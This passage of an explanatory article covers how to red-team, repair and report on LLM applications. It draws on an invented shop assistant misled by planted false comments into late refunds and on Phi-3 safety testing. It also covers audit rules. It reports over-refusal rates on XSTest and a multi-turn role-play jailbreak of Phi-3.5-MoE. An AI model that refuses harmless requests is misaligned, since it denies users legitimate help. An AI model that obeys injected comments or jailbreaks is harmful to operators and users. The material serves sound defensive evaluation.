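A leaked address is more urgent than a wrongly refused refund, despite their equal scores, because the leak could put someone in physical danger and can't be undone, while the shop can still pay the refund. The multiplication also treats a consequence rated 4 as exactly twice as bad as one rated 2, which nobody has established.

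A single score for the whole system, such as an average of the model and application grades, loses even more information because it hides how the importance of one finding depends on another. For example, if the model follows false comments 20% of the time, that matters little for late refunds when the refund tool's date check is sound, but a great deal when the check is broken.

Even rates based on the same scale can mislead if they use different cutoffs. Microsoft rated replies from its Phi-3 models for harm on a scale from 0 to 7, according to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024). For Phi-3-mini, it reported rates of 12.3% for jailbreaks and 0.7% for continuing a harmful text. The jailbreak rate included every reply rated 1 or above, while the other included only replies rated 3 or above, so the gap doesn't show that jailbreaks were the larger problem.

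### What to put in the report

OWASP advises testers to record every vulnerability and attack scenario and to give clear repair steps. But a list of failures is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because 30 wrong refunds could come from 40 attempts or 40,000. The shop's test is invented, and so is its report on the comment, which has seven entries.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Versions | Model, system prompt, help pages, refund tool and detector, each with a version number or date |
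| Access | An ordinary customer account, permission to post comments, and a copy of the system prompt |
| Attempt budget | 1,000 questions, all logged, including those after the first success |
| Judge | The payment log for refunds, and two people for wrongful refusals |
| Failures | 30 late refunds, with the inputs and steps needed to reproduce them |
| Untested areas | The payment company's servers, customers who write in Portuguese, and fraud rings |
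| Remaining risk | After the repair, a false comment can still produce a false promise. The head of the refund desk accepts this until the shop changes its search index |

Naming the person who accepts the remaining risk gives somebody a reason to read that entry.

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has similar requirements for the most advanced models. Providers who sign its safety chapter must explain how they scored their tests, what access they gave testers, and what limits each safeguard has. They must also describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their reasons for releasing the model. The shop could likewise state that its assessment lapses as soon as the assistant gets another payment tool.

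Providers must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This makes it harder to show only flattering examples, but if an attack works 3% of the time, there is an 86% chance that five random runs will include no successes. The code also requires them to include any trajectory that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

### Testing and repairing Phi-3

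Microsoft fixed safety problems in its Phi-3 models in repeated cycles. The developers assembled examples of safe behaviour, fine-tuned a model on them, and used benchmarks to choose a candidate. An independent red team then attacked the candidate, playing both a user who directly asks for harmful content and one who tries public jailbreaks, simple encodings or a gradually escalating conversation. The developers used the benchmark results and the red team's findings to decide what to address in the next round of training.

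After several cycles, the models gave 75% fewer harmful responses on average to a set of the red team's prompts. This result doesn't show how the models would handle new attacks. The red team's findings had shaped some of the training examples, so part of the improvement may come from the models learning to resist that team's style of attack.

For example, a later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, resisted well-known jailbreaks in tests, but a role-play spread over several messages got it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages tested.

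Microsoft also checked how often the models refused harmless requests, using 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones from a public test called XSTest.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* presents this as a trade-off in which models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. But the trade-off can't be very strict, because Llama 3 refused slightly more unsafe prompts than Phi-3-medium and only about a fifth as many safe ones. Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals than these rates suggest, since the safe prompts in XSTest are meant to sound risky.

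### Retesting with old and new attacks

A regression test reruns an old failure after every change to check that it hasn't returned. The test is necessary and takes few resources, but a repair can pass it by blocking only the attacks the developers have already seen. Suppose the shop adds ten examples of false comments to the system prompt, and the testers measure the model before and after.

| Test | Before | After |
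|---|---|---|
| Follows the testers' original comments | 40 of 200 (20%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Follows new comments by someone who hasn't seen the originals | 38 of 200 (19%) | 28 of 200 (14%) |
| Refuses honest claims | 20 of 500 (4%) | 45 of 500 (9%) |

In these invented results, the paragraph almost eliminated the known attack. The fall from 38 to 28 with new comments could easily be luck, so it is little evidence that the paragraph helps against them. The rise in wrongful refusals is too large to be explained by chance. The shop should remove the paragraph, especially since the corrected date check already prevents the late refunds.

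Once the developers have seen a new attack, they can add it to their regression tests, but somebody has to write attacks they haven't seen for the next cycle. It also helps to have one tester who knows exactly how the fix works and tries to get around it, because a persistent attacker may work out how the fix works.

Testing the repaired step on its own saves a lot of time because it takes fewer runs. To have an 80% chance of confirming, at the usual 5% significance level, that the model's failure rate has fallen from 20% to 5%, testers need about 75 runs before the repair and 75 after it. Through the whole chain, the same improvement would appear as a fall from 3% to 0.75%, and they would need about 570 runs before and 570 after. They should still run the complete chain after the repair, in case the change has broken something else.

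### What the rules require as of December 2026

Since August 2, 2025, *Article 55* of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. These are models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Providers can use the code of practice to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the safety chapter concerns only a few providers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta isn't on the Commission's list of signatories, but providers that don't sign still have to obey Article 55.

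The code mentions red teaming as one possible evaluation method, but it requires open-ended testing and tests of whether safeguards withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. Providers must usually also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, and they criticise the code for not defining "appropriate" access. The code gives some guidance, such as providing a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but it leaves providers a lot of room to decide what each test requires.

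In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires these audits from January 1, 2028 for developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The act concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

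The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, which are developers' written plans for assessing and reducing those risks. The Act doesn't require the auditor to attack the model, so a developer could pass without the auditor ever prompting it. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish the audit report, but may redact trade secrets and security details.

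| Layer | EU Article 55 and the code | Illinois audits |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Adversarial testing for systemic risks | Compliance with the plan for catastrophic risks |
| Application | Foreseeable tools and software around the model, as context for testing it | No separate test of applications |
| Infrastructure | Protection of the model's parameters and the systems that hold them | Security practices for unreleased parameters |
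| Runtime behaviour | Monitoring after release, including in the provider's own products | Response to serious incidents, and risks from the developer's internal use |

None of this requires the shop to test its refund tool, because the duties fall on the companies that develop the largest models. Colorado's 2024 law would have given a wider range of companies a legal defence if they followed a recognised risk framework and found and fixed violations, for example through red teaming. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the state replaced the law in May, before it took effect, and dropped the defence.

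Congress could also change the Illinois audits before they begin. The proposed FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new auditing duties on AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). One of the bill's sponsors proposed in November that more protective state laws should remain in force. The bill hasn't passed, so its effect on Illinois is uncertain.

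### Questions for a buyer or auditor

A buyer who sees only a certificate or an attack success rate can learn much more from a few direct questions:

- **Which version did you test, and what has changed since?** The answer should cover the system prompt, tools and data as well as the model.
- **Did you attack the complete product or only the model?** A supplier that tested only the model should be able to say who is responsible for the rest.
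- **How many attempts did each goal get, and who judged them?** Ask for the number of failures and the number of attempts, as well as the percentage.
- **May I see random transcripts and the worst failures?** Random samples give an idea of ordinary behaviour but will often miss rare damage.
- **Which repairs does code enforce, and which depend on the model following an instruction?** For a limit on payments or access to private data, the buyer should want code.
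- **Who wrote the attacks for the retest?** If the developers had already seen all of them, the repair may work only on those attacks.
- **How did the repair affect honest users?** The supplier should have measured wrongful refusals before and after it.
- **What did outside testers have access to, and could they publish their findings?** The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that outside assessments complement internal testing but don't replace it. That view suits its members, but it is reasonable, since internal teams know their systems better. A buyer should ask for both sets of results.
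- **What did you leave untested, and who accepted that risk?** The shop, for example, would have to name Portuguese-speaking customers and the payment company's servers.
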